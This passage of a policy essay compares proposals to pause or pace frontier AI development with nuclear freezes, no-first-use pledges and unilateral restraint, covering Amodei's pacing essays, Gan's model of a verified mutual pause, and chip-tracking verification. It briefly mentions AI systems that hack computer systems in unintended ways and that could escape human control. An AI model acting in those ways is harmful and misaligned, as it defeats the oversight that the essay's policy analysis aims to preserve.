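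None of these commitments requires a company to slow down. If an auditor found that a model's safeguards were broken, the company would have to repair them, but it hasn't promised to stop training in the meantime. (Some firms have published stricter commitments of their own.) However, the companies also committed to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A company that couldn't ensure this for its next model would have to hold the model back to keep its word.

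The accord doesn't forbid restraint either. Its signatories said that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A government that leaves safety to companies has little basis to object that a company holding back for safety reasons is taking over the government's role.

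Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's new task force on AI, took a similar position in October. Discussing AI systems that hack websites, he told developers, "If your product does that, you are responsible." MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force is considering mandatory incident reports, though Clayton also said he didn't want to hold developers back. The task force's recommendations are due around the beginning of February 2027.

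### Why a firm's pause does not disarm its country

If Britain had scrapped its nuclear weapons, no other British institution could have supplied a deterrent. When an AI firm stops training new models, though, its government can still pay a national laboratory or another company to do the work. It may also be able to compel the firm to resume. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require American companies to accept defence contracts and fill them first. It is much less clear that he could use the act to make a company train a model it considers dangerous. The government decides whether to seek a replacement, but how quickly others would fill the gap is uncertain.

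The country also keeps its existing models. A paused developer can still supply them to the army and to the people who defend computer networks, whereas a state that dismantles its missiles loses its existing power to retaliate.

The counterargument is that a few companies hold most of the capability. Mark Zuckerberg described the accord's signatories as the leaders of every major American lab. If most of them stopped together, the government would have money and legal powers but few people who could do the work, and it is hard to force a reluctant researcher to be inventive. Amodei, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all spoke in favour of a slower pace on the same September weekend. If they had all acted on it, a handful of executives might have brought about something close to national restraint without a vote.

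A firm needs a justification for endangering people, but it doesn't normally need one for declining to make a new product, since nobody is entitled to its next model. A firm with no mandate to race for the nation can therefore normally still hold back, even if doing so slows the nation down.

The companies' size gives them duties about how they stop. Striking nurses usually keep emergency wards open. Developers who paused together would similarly owe the government some warning, an honest account of what they had found, and continued access to the systems that others rely on.

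Concentration is also a reason for the state to decide whether AI companies race or stop. The more a country's security depends on five or six companies, the less sense it makes to leave that decision to them. People who say that a pause by these companies would disarm the country are therefore arguing for public control, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's opposition to new rules.

### Whether national security favours dropping safeguards

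States, unlike private firms, have a duty to protect their citizens, and American officials often cite this duty as a reason not to regulate AI. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that if Congress rushed to regulate, the country would lose the AI race to China, "and that is a threat to every single American".

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that a month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He argues that they rely on three false assumptions: that a lead gained by deregulating will last, that regulation slows innovation, and that the country will be safer overall if it races without safeguards.

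He disputes the first assumption, reporting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months. If advantages vanish that fast, he sees no sense in giving up safety for them. But a small gap in test scores can still represent months of work, and the estimate quoted earlier put China about seven months behind on average. If that lag persists year after year, the United States has a short but lasting lead.

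Abiri says that companies find well-designed rules helpful because they reduce uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped to create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. The comparison is weak because emissions rules rewarded companies for selling a different kind of car, while a rule that stops a training run until the model passes a test delays development. Where Abiri is right and a safeguard puts companies at no disadvantage, a state can keep it whatever its rivals do.

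His third argument matters most for the state's duty. He expects deregulation to make information warfare easier in the near term, then to spread the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually to bring systems that nobody can control. Even a government that cares only about its own citizens has to count these dangers, because an accident in an American laboratory would kill Americans too. The state still has a duty to protect its citizens from domestic companies when it faces foreign enemies.

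Abiri finds a similar pattern in China. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, and one scholar he cites thinks such leniency gives Chinese firms a short-term advantage. But the final rules required companies to file their algorithms and undergo security assessments. Some of these rules serve censorship more than safety. Even so, they weaken the argument that any regulation would give the lead to an unregulated rival.

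Leavy (2026), who fears a Chinese lead, argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that the two ways to win the AI race are to publish the open-weight model that everyone else builds on and to reach superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan would prevent both. He argues that China already leads in open models, and that people downloaded its Qwen model three billion times in six months, which gives China influence across the developing world.

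This is a fair objection to rules that would in effect ban American open-weight models. But Leavy's two routes to victory conflict, because an American company that published its best model would also give it to Chinese laboratories. Downloads are also a better measure of commercial influence than of military danger. The fear of losing the race to superintelligence is more serious, but, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued, progress fast enough to make a short lead decisive would also make loss of control more likely.

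Abiri's main point about leads, that AI capabilities spread quickly, also implies a limit on what American safeguards can do. If Chinese open-weight models catch up within months, a rule that keeps dangerous biological knowledge out of American models delays its spread only by those months. Some protections work no matter who built the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which Abiri mentions. Screening could stop a terrorist who used a Chinese model as easily as one who used an American one. A government worried about China has a strong reason to adopt such measures even if no other country does, and they would delay its AI developers very little.

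## Freeze, no first use and minimum deterrence

In the early 1980s many people thought the arms race was reckless but did not want their own country to disarm alone. Most of them supported one or more of three narrower positions.

| | Gives up | Keeps | Needs a partner? | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze | New tests, production and deployment | Every existing weapon | Yes, as its supporters proposed it | Locks in a disadvantage |
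| No first use | The nuclear answer to a conventional attack | The whole arsenal, for retaliation | No | Weakens protection against conventional attack |
| Minimum deterrence | Everything beyond a small retaliatory force | Enough to destroy some cities | No | A surprise first strike might destroy the force |

### The freeze

Randall Forsberg, an American defence analyst, wrote the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* in 1980. She asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. She wrote that the two countries had about 50,000 warheads and planned to build over 20,000 more within a decade. Under her proposal, neither country had to dismantle anything or stop first. She expected a complete halt to be easier to verify than a partial one, since any new missile would be a violation.

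President Reagan called a freeze "a very dangerous fraud". The Soviets had already deployed hundreds of SS-20 missiles, many of them within range of Western Europe, and the American missiles meant to counter them had not yet arrived. A freeze in 1982 would have left the SS-20s in place and cancelled the American deployment. Supporters replied that the two sides were roughly equal overall, because the United States had more warheads on submarines and bombers.

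Reagan's objection to a freeze was reasonable in the case of the missiles in Europe. But when two countries build at different times, one of them is nearly always about to deploy something the other already has, so the same objection could be raised in almost any year.

### No first use

NATO planned to use nuclear weapons if it was losing a conventional war. In spring 1982 four former American officials, McGeorge Bundy, George Kennan, Robert McNamara and Gerard Smith, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that it should move towards a policy of no first use. Bundy had been national security adviser and McNamara defence secretary when NATO was adopting the strategy they now criticised. The four wrote that nobody had given a persuasive reason to expect even the smallest use of nuclear weapons to stay limited, so going first would probably destroy the countries NATO was defending. They wanted the alliance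 to strengthen its conventional forces so that it would not need to threaten first use.

Four West Germans answered in the next issue. They thought the pledge would make a conventional war more likely, because the Soviet Union would no longer fear that an invasion might turn nuclear. Such a war would have devastated Germany even without nuclear weapons. This objection is weaker if the conventional defence is strong, and the Americans had made a stronger defence part of their proposal, but it is unclear whether Western voters would have paid for it.

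China has unilaterally pledged since its first nuclear test, in October 1964, never to use nuclear weapons first in any circumstances. The Soviet Union made a similar pledge in June 1982, and Russia dropped it in 1993. East German military records later showed that the Warsaw Pact had rehearsed early nuclear strikes, so the Soviet pledge may have meant little. China's pledge was easier to believe because China reportedly stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles for decades.

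### Minimum deterrence

Bundy wrote in 1969 that political leaders would regard even one hydrogen bomb on one of their own cities as a catastrophic blunder, and ten bombs on ten cities as a disaster beyond history. If he was right, a force that can reliably deliver ten bombs deters about as well as one that can deliver thousands.

A small nuclear force may not reliably survive a first strike. In a hypothetical case, an attacker aims two warheads at each missile silo, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying it. On average, one silo in 25 survives. A country with 1,000 silos keeps 40 missiles, but one with 100 keeps only four, which missile defences might stop. The attacker also needs only 200 warheads to strike the smaller force. Britain avoids this problem by keeping a submarine hidden at sea, though a navy that found it could eliminate the whole deterrent at once.

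Small forces also make cheating more rewarding. If a treaty allows each side 5,000 warheads, a state that hides another 100 gains 2 per cent. If the limit is 100, hiding the same number doubles its force.

### The moral objections that remained

All three positions appealed to people who accepted deterrence but not how much danger it carried. Someone could support a freeze without trusting the Soviets, or believe in retaliation but think it mad to start a nuclear war. The American Catholic bishops, who would not endorse unilateral disarmament, called in 1983 for a verifiable halt by both sides and said they could imagine no situation that justified using nuclear weapons first.

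None of these positions meets Kenny's objection to the willingness of missile crews to kill millions of civilians. A freeze leaves the crews and their orders unchanged. No first use removes the intention to start a nuclear war but keeps the intention to retaliate. Minimum deterrence may be worse than a large arsenal in this respect, because a small force usually has to threaten cities. Minimum deterrence is better by Lackey's standard, because fewer weapons put fewer bystanders at risk, including from nuclear winter. A freeze does less for bystanders, since it only prevents new weapons from adding to the danger.

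### A pause or a capability cap

The AI proposal most like a freeze is a halt to training more capable models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs, measured in FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations), and restrict dangerous research. Existing AI applications would stay available, much as Forsberg's freeze left existing weapons in place.

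But a frozen model can change much more than a missile left in its silo, because people can make it more useful and more dangerous without further training by giving it better tools or more computers to run on.

Americans feared that a nuclear freeze would preserve a Soviet advantage, whereas in AI the suspicion is that a slowdown would benefit the leading developer, which has been calling for one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. This is a good reason to let somebody other than Anthropic set the terms, but it doesn't show that the present pace is safe.

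### A pledge against certain uses

Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons resembles no first use, because the company kept the technology but ruled out some uses. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed a letter urging them to refuse the same uses.

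China's no-first-use pledge means that China will not start a nuclear war, even if no other country joins. A company's refusal to sell achieves less when the customer can buy from a rival. As a model for AI, the pledge also does not address loss of control, the danger that most worries people who want a pause.

No first use is also conditional, since a state that makes the pledge may still retaliate. A closer AI counterpart would be a government's promise not to start AI-run cyberattacks while reserving the right to respond to them. Victims of cyberattacks often can't tell who attacked them, so it would be harder to judge whether a government had kept this promise than one about nuclear weapons.

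### Staying close behind the frontier

A developer could aim to be good enough to earn money, study dangerous behaviour and have governments listen to it, without trying to be first. This looks like minimum deterrence, because the developer has to decide how much capability is enough.

A few surviving warheads can deter a superpower because each would do terrible damage, however many warheads the other side has. A developer whose model is six months behind the best has no comparable guarantee. Its model may be good enough for most purposes, but not for defending a network against attacks that only the best model can devise. The counterpart of a surprise first strike is a sudden acceleration by the leader, perhaps with AI doing the research, which could make a six-month gap decisive. Developers also can't all adopt a policy of staying behind the best model, because one of them has to be in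 front.

Anthropic seems to have mixed views on this position. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz recounts a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, including that the company said "you can't do safety from second place". Yet Dario Amodei, its chief executive, says in a footnote to his November essay that setting a good example still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If he is right, a developer could give up the lead and keep part of the influence that was supposed to justify racing for it.

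### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training whenever its ability to build more powerful models outpaced its safety measures. The pledge did not depend on what rivals did, though the policy allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless AI development was leading towards catastrophe.

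Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It committed instead to publishing safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of its models. Calvin's list includes this change too, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei answered him with a list of costly choices, including delaying Mythos and not selling to companies based in China. Those choices are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but they don't show what it will do if its next model is dangerous and a rival is close behind.

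Forsberg wanted the superpowers to stop together because they were roughly equal, but under the new condition Anthropic would stop only if it were well ahead. Leading models rarely stay ahead for long, so this condition may seldom be met.

### A letter, two essays and a plan

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter signed by frontier AI lab employees in July 2026, asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development. It said the world did not yet have such tools, and it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. By one rough count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, nearly 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

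Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which committed them to nothing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought it understated the danger. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz defends the letter's vagueness because it let people with very different fears sign the same request.

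In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely embarrassed it. The second step requires the US government to exempt the companies from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from agreeing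 to hold back a product. The third includes the speed limit on self-improving AI, which Amodei compared to Cold War missile treaties and called just at the edge of the possible.

Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much from the weak models of the time about controlling stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise does not depend on what rivals do, but he gives no test for when it would apply.

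Forsberg's supporters wanted a halt if the Soviets joined it, but it is less clear that Amodei would want a pause even if China joined. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks him to state his position plainly, because his belief in AI's benefits would count against any pause, however many countries took part.

Alongside the November essay, Anthropic delayed a training run and adopted a rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

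Plan A, which the research group AI Futures Project published in July, goes much further. The group's *AI 2040* recommends the plan, under which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments reach an agreement in 2029, let AI advance until 2035, pause development when it matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, training takes place only in audited data centres, and inspectors count the chips. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) gives a target of tracking 98.5 per cent of chips, using technology that would take one or two years to develop.

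Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the plan's writers gave individual estimates of 3 to 15 per cent for its chance of happening, and that their analysis put the chance of such an agreement collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. This is a fair criticism of the scenario, but the plan can still help work out what an agreement would have to contain.

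### Counting missiles and watching training runs

Satellites could detect missile silos, submarine yards and bomber bases, but warheads were small and easy to hide, so the early agreements limited launchers. In 1972 the superpowers froze the number of their land-based launchers, and then both fitted several warheads to each missile. They kept to the limit, but the number of launchers was no longer a very good measure of the danger.

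Later treaties also relied on inspectors. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let Americans watch the gates of a Soviet missile factory for years. Știrile ProTV's *Nu știm ce urmează, învață singură* reports that Anthropic cited this treaty as a precedent in a June 2026 post, but warned that such arrangements had taken decades to build and that AI would leave less time. Anthropic also argued in the post that the world should have the option of a temporary pause and a way to check that everyone was complying (Financial Express' *Anthropic warns ‘self-improving AI’ could arrive sooner than expected*).

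Verification of an AI freeze could focus on chips, as nuclear verification focused on launchers. Few companies make the most advanced chips, and a large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a lot of electricity and cooling. But the same chips can answer customers' questions and train new models, so an inspector has to know what they are being used for as well as where they are.

Algorithms are even harder to restrict, because a better training method can fit in a short document or in a researcher's head. If improved methods doubled what each operation achieves every year (a hypothetical rate), a fixed FLOP cap would permit eight times as much effective training after three years. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict the research, as the 2025 proposal does.

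For now, outsiders cannot see most voluntary restraint. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date of the delayed training run, and that the company decides for itself which research counts as safety work under its 14-day rule. Embedded evaluators could check both, but Mowshowitz says the companies are not giving them the same access as employees because the companies have trade secrets to protect. The same problem made nuclear inspections hard to agree on, since an inspector who can find a hidden missile may also learn how to attack the permitted ones.

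### How long a mutual pause could last

A state that finds its rival cheating needs time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a mutual pause that centers on this response time.

Li Gan's model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's discoveries, which he calls diffusion. If its own research moves at a constant speed a, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap G each month, it catches a leader that has stopped after this many months:

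ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Diffusion slows as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than the original six months. In the full model, research also speeds up over time. Gan sets the numbers so that the follower needs 12 months to catch up, a figure he takes from the AI Futures Project. With these numbers, about 81 per cent of the follower's progress initially comes from diffusion, and a leader could pause alone for a year before the follower overtook it.

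If both sides pause, the gap between them stays the same. But Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a follower that starts cheating two years into the pause has far more of it than one that cheats from the first day, and catches up faster.

He then gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 0.6 if it pauses while the other gets away with cheating. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, both countries go back to racing. To deter cheating, inspectors need at least a 32 per cent chance of catching it in time, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for complying.

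The less time inspectors have, the more monitoring they need to reach 32 per cent. No country will accept monitoring that costs more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At the cost Gan chose, monitoring can meet both requirements only if the follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of pausing after monitoring costs (racing is worth 1.0) |
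| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, although the follower is no closer to the leader than on the first day. Other assumptions move the date:

| Change | Last month the agreement can hold |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
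| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |

By the estimate quoted earlier, American labs have sixteen times the computing power of Chinese ones, so China is closer to Gan's original follower than to the equal follower in the last row. Two American labs are much closer to equal, so a pact between them would need more monitoring, but they share a government that could enforce it.

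### What the model assumes

Gan says the dates are not forecasts, because he chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration. The shrinking response time is better founded, because it follows whenever computing power grows while capabilities stay the same.

A more doubtful assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes the frozen frontier. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after three years and still reaches the most advanced AI first. So the cheating matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself.

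The model's results are also fairly favourable to acting alone. In Gan's scenario, which uses pessimistic inputs, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, spent on safety research, lowers it to 29 per cent, and a 12-month pause by both lowers it only slightly further, to 27 per cent. The main advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer. But these figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes its project. If the follower also finishes, the leader's pause reduces the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent.

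Gan's agreement also depends on a threat to resume racing, which raises a new form of Kavka's problem. If a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, a country that catches its rival cheating is better off continuing to wait. The rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. In Gan's scenario, the threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement then works from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

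Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, so on Gan's figures it would need much cheaper monitoring or other safeguards. The 1.5 per cent of chips that Plan A leaves untracked could also matter, because in Gan's calibration the follower's own research needs computing power equal to only about 1.7 per cent of the leader's. If one side held most of the untracked chips, they might be nearly enough for a secret programme. The calibration is too rough to settle this, but it suggests that tracking 98.5 per cent of chips is less reassuring than it sounds.

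Forsberg wanted to stop the production of weapons as well as their deployment. A pause on training that lets companies keep adding chips is more like a freeze that leaves the missile factories running. If computing power also stopped growing, the follower in Gan's model would still need 12 months to catch up when the pause ended. Such an agreement would be much more expensive, because the chips that shorten the warning time also serve ordinary customers.

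## What happened when one side held back first

A government often has to show restraint before it can find out how a rival will respond. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood published a plan for testing the response at low risk, and several leaders have since tried something similar, whether or not they knew of his work.

### Osgood's scheme

Osgood called his plan GRIT, usually expanded as Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction. One side takes a small conciliatory step and invites the other to match it. If the rival does, the first side takes a bigger step, and so on. Osgood described this as an arms race in reverse. According to the Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he reasoned that the superpowers were already in the habit of copying each other's hostile moves, so one of them could try giving the other something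 peaceful to copy. He suggested withdrawing from some foreign bases, or changing the American early warning system so that it also warned the Soviets of an American attack.

His book set six rules, which Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes:

- Match the risk of each step to how much the rival has reciprocated so far.
- Vary the steps, using science, trade and law as well as weapons, in different parts of the world.
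- Don't let the rival predict the next step before its announcement.
- Sincerely intend to reduce tension.
- Announce each step publicly before taking it, as part of a deliberate policy, and invite a response.
- Keep going for a considerable time, even if the rival doesn't respond at once or trouble breaks out elsewhere.

Under Osgood's proposal, the country that moved first would have kept the ability to retaliate throughout, which is why *Unilateral Initiatives* calls such a step "considerably less encompassing than unilateral disarmament". Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), explains that each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the side taking it, but large and indisputable enough to convince the rival that something has changed. It isn't always possible to meet both conditions.

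The arms control researcher Bidgood credits Nicholas Wheeler with identifying another weakness in the scheme. A rival that is trustworthy on small matters may not be on large ones, and the temptation to cheat grows with every round. Osgood seems to have worried about this. When he revised his rules in 1980, he put much more emphasis on protecting the first mover if the other side defected.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

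On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. The Soviets had just finished a large series of tests, but the Americans and British were about to begin theirs and kept testing through the summer. President Eisenhower had proposed technical talks on how to verify a test ban, and Soviet scientists took part and, as Goodby recounts, agreed on a monitoring system. In August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviets also stopped. The Soviets had resumed testing by that date, and exploded their last two bombs before the pause in early November. After that none of the three countries tested for almost 34 months, although no treaty required them to stop.

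The Soviet Union broke the pause on 1 September 1961. It set off dozens of bombs in about two months, including one of roughly 50 megatons, the largest human-made explosion ever. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the first Soviet test. American officials said that Moscow must have been preparing in secret while it negotiated, because such a large series takes months to organise. Moscow cited the Berlin crisis and the tests that France, an American ally, had begun in 1960. Eisenhower had also declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume. These explanations are compatible. The pause lasted as long as neither side badly wanted to test, and the side that resumed first had the advantage of choosing the date.

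President Kennedy tried again on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In a speech at American University, he said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days of the speech the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and within about six weeks they completed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. Over the following months, according to Russia Matters, both governments announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for warheads, and pulled some troops back from the front lines in Central Europe, without negotiating any of this in detail.

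In "The Kennedy Experiment", the sociologist Amitai Etzioni found that the Soviets reciprocated in these exchanges and then made offers of their own. Washington had to respond or harm the improved relations, but if it kept responding it might lose control of the process. By the autumn, with West Germany objecting bitterly and an election year coming, the administration let the exchange lapse. Bunn thinks Etzioni missed further steps taken under President Johnson.

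This is the best evidence for Osgood's scheme, but the Soviet response has several other explanations. The missile crisis had frightened both leaders. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, and a thesis by Wang (2020) argues that Kennedy's pursuit of the test ban worsened the quarrel, so Khrushchev may have had less Chinese goodwill to protect. Missiles were making bombers less important. Kennedy also announced in the same speech that the Soviets had agreed to high-level talks on a test ban, so the most important response was partly under way before he made his offer.

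The steps also required little sacrifice. A writer in The New York Review of Books called the test ban the outstanding example of a "theater of delusion", and both countries kept testing underground for decades. That is a fair criticism of how much the treaty limited weapons, but it is weaker as an objection to Osgood, because he wanted the first steps to require little sacrifice.

It isn't clear that Kennedy was following Osgood. Bunn says Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and Bidgood found it listed twice in Kennedy's papers, once as a gift. But Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

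### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of American stocks and limited research to defence. His advisers thought germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use in war, especially to a country with nuclear weapons. They also didn't want to advertise a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy.

The first response was encouraging, as the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 banning the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. But the treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviets then secretly expanded their programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and it was only in 1992 that President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the military was responsible.

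Some Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans had hidden their programme rather than ended it. Leading Soviet biologists also wanted money for genetics, which the military would provide. Because nobody could check compliance with the ban, it was easy to satisfy both groups.

Opponents of acting first can fairly cite this case, because the Soviet Union agreed to the same restraint and used the agreement as cover. But the United States had given up weapons it hardly valued, and its nuclear weapons still deterred a germ attack. Keeping the American programme would probably not have prevented the Soviet one, which began before Nixon decided to end the American programme. The people the Soviet programme killed were its own citizens, in Sverdlovsk. A hidden AI project could also harm its own country first, but it might produce something far more useful to its owner than anthrax.

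### Gorbachev's moratorium and the cuts of 1991

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join him. He extended the halt several times, until February 1987, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. Reagan's officials said that the Soviets had hurried through their own tests beforehand, that nobody could verify a complete ban and that America needed to test as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

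Gorbachev had followed most of Osgood's rules. His moratorium was public and easy to reverse, and he kept it up for 18 months without a matching response. He let American scientists from a private group install seismometers near the main Soviet test site in 1986, which weakened the argument about verification. But the American government wanted to go on testing. Gorbachev's admirers say the moratorium still helped by making him seem trustworthy before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Others credit the missiles NATO had deployed in Europe for that treaty. Both claims are hard to test.

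The largest reciprocal cuts came in 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, including about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 missile warheads. It would also remove tactical weapons from its ships and take its bombers and 450 older long-range missiles off alert. Eight days later Gorbachev promised similar cuts in short-range weapons, took 503 long-range missiles off alert, and said he would reduce strategic warheads to 5,000, below the 6,000 allowed by a treaty signed that summer. He also stopped testing for a year, and in 1992 the US Congress paused American tests. By some estimates the two countries withdrew as many as 17,000 tactical warheads.

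Bidgood counts Bush's initiative as an example of GRIT, and the speed of the Soviet reply supports her. But both sides also had other reasons to make cuts. Soviet hardliners had attempted a coup in August, the country was breaking up, and both governments were afraid of losing track of warheads stationed in its republics. Germany had reunified, so short-range weapons in Europe would now have hit friendly territory. No inspectors verified the promises, and American officials later accused Russia of breaking some of them. Even so, both sides quickly got rid of a great many weapons, probably more than they could have in that time by negotiating a treaty that counted every artillery shell.

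### South Africa and Ukraine

South Africa built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them on the orders of President F. W. de Klerk. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk revealed in 1993 that the bombs had existed. Nobody attacked or blackmailed the country, but Cuban troops had been leaving Angola and the Soviet threat was disappearing, so most of the danger had passed before it disarmed. Some people suspect the white government also wanted to keep the bombs from its successors. Because South Africa disarmed in secret and had no nuclear-armed neighbour, its example is weak evidence of whether a rival would reciprocate.

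Ukraine's experience was much worse. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders, and by June 1996 Ukraine had sent the last warheads to Russia. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent. Bill Clinton, who as president had pressed Ukraine to disarm, said in 2023 that he felt terrible about having done so.

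The objection to this reading is that Ukraine never had a working deterrent to give up. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed years and a lot of money to take over the warheads and maintain them. In the meantime it might have lost Western support or given Russia a reason to attack sooner. Ukraine also negotiated reactor fuel and financial help in exchange for the warheads, so it did not disarm unilaterally. Still, it gave up a possible deterrent, relied on a promise, and later suffered the kind of invasion a deterrent is supposed to prevent. Its experience seems to be reasonable evidence against accepting written assurances from a stronger neighbour, but weaker evidence about whether keeping the warheads would have prevented the invasion.

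### What the successful steps had in common

Leaving out South Africa and Ukraine, where no rival was expected to disarm in return, there are five cases:

| First step | Visible? | Reversible? | Cheap for the first mover? | Did the rival have its own reason to stop? | Did the rival match it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | Mostly | Yes | Yes, at first | Yes | Yes, after seven months |
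| Kennedy, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nixon, 1969 | Partly | Slowly | Yes | No | Only on paper |
| Gorbachev, 1985 | Yes | Yes | Fairly | No | No |
| Bush, 1991 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

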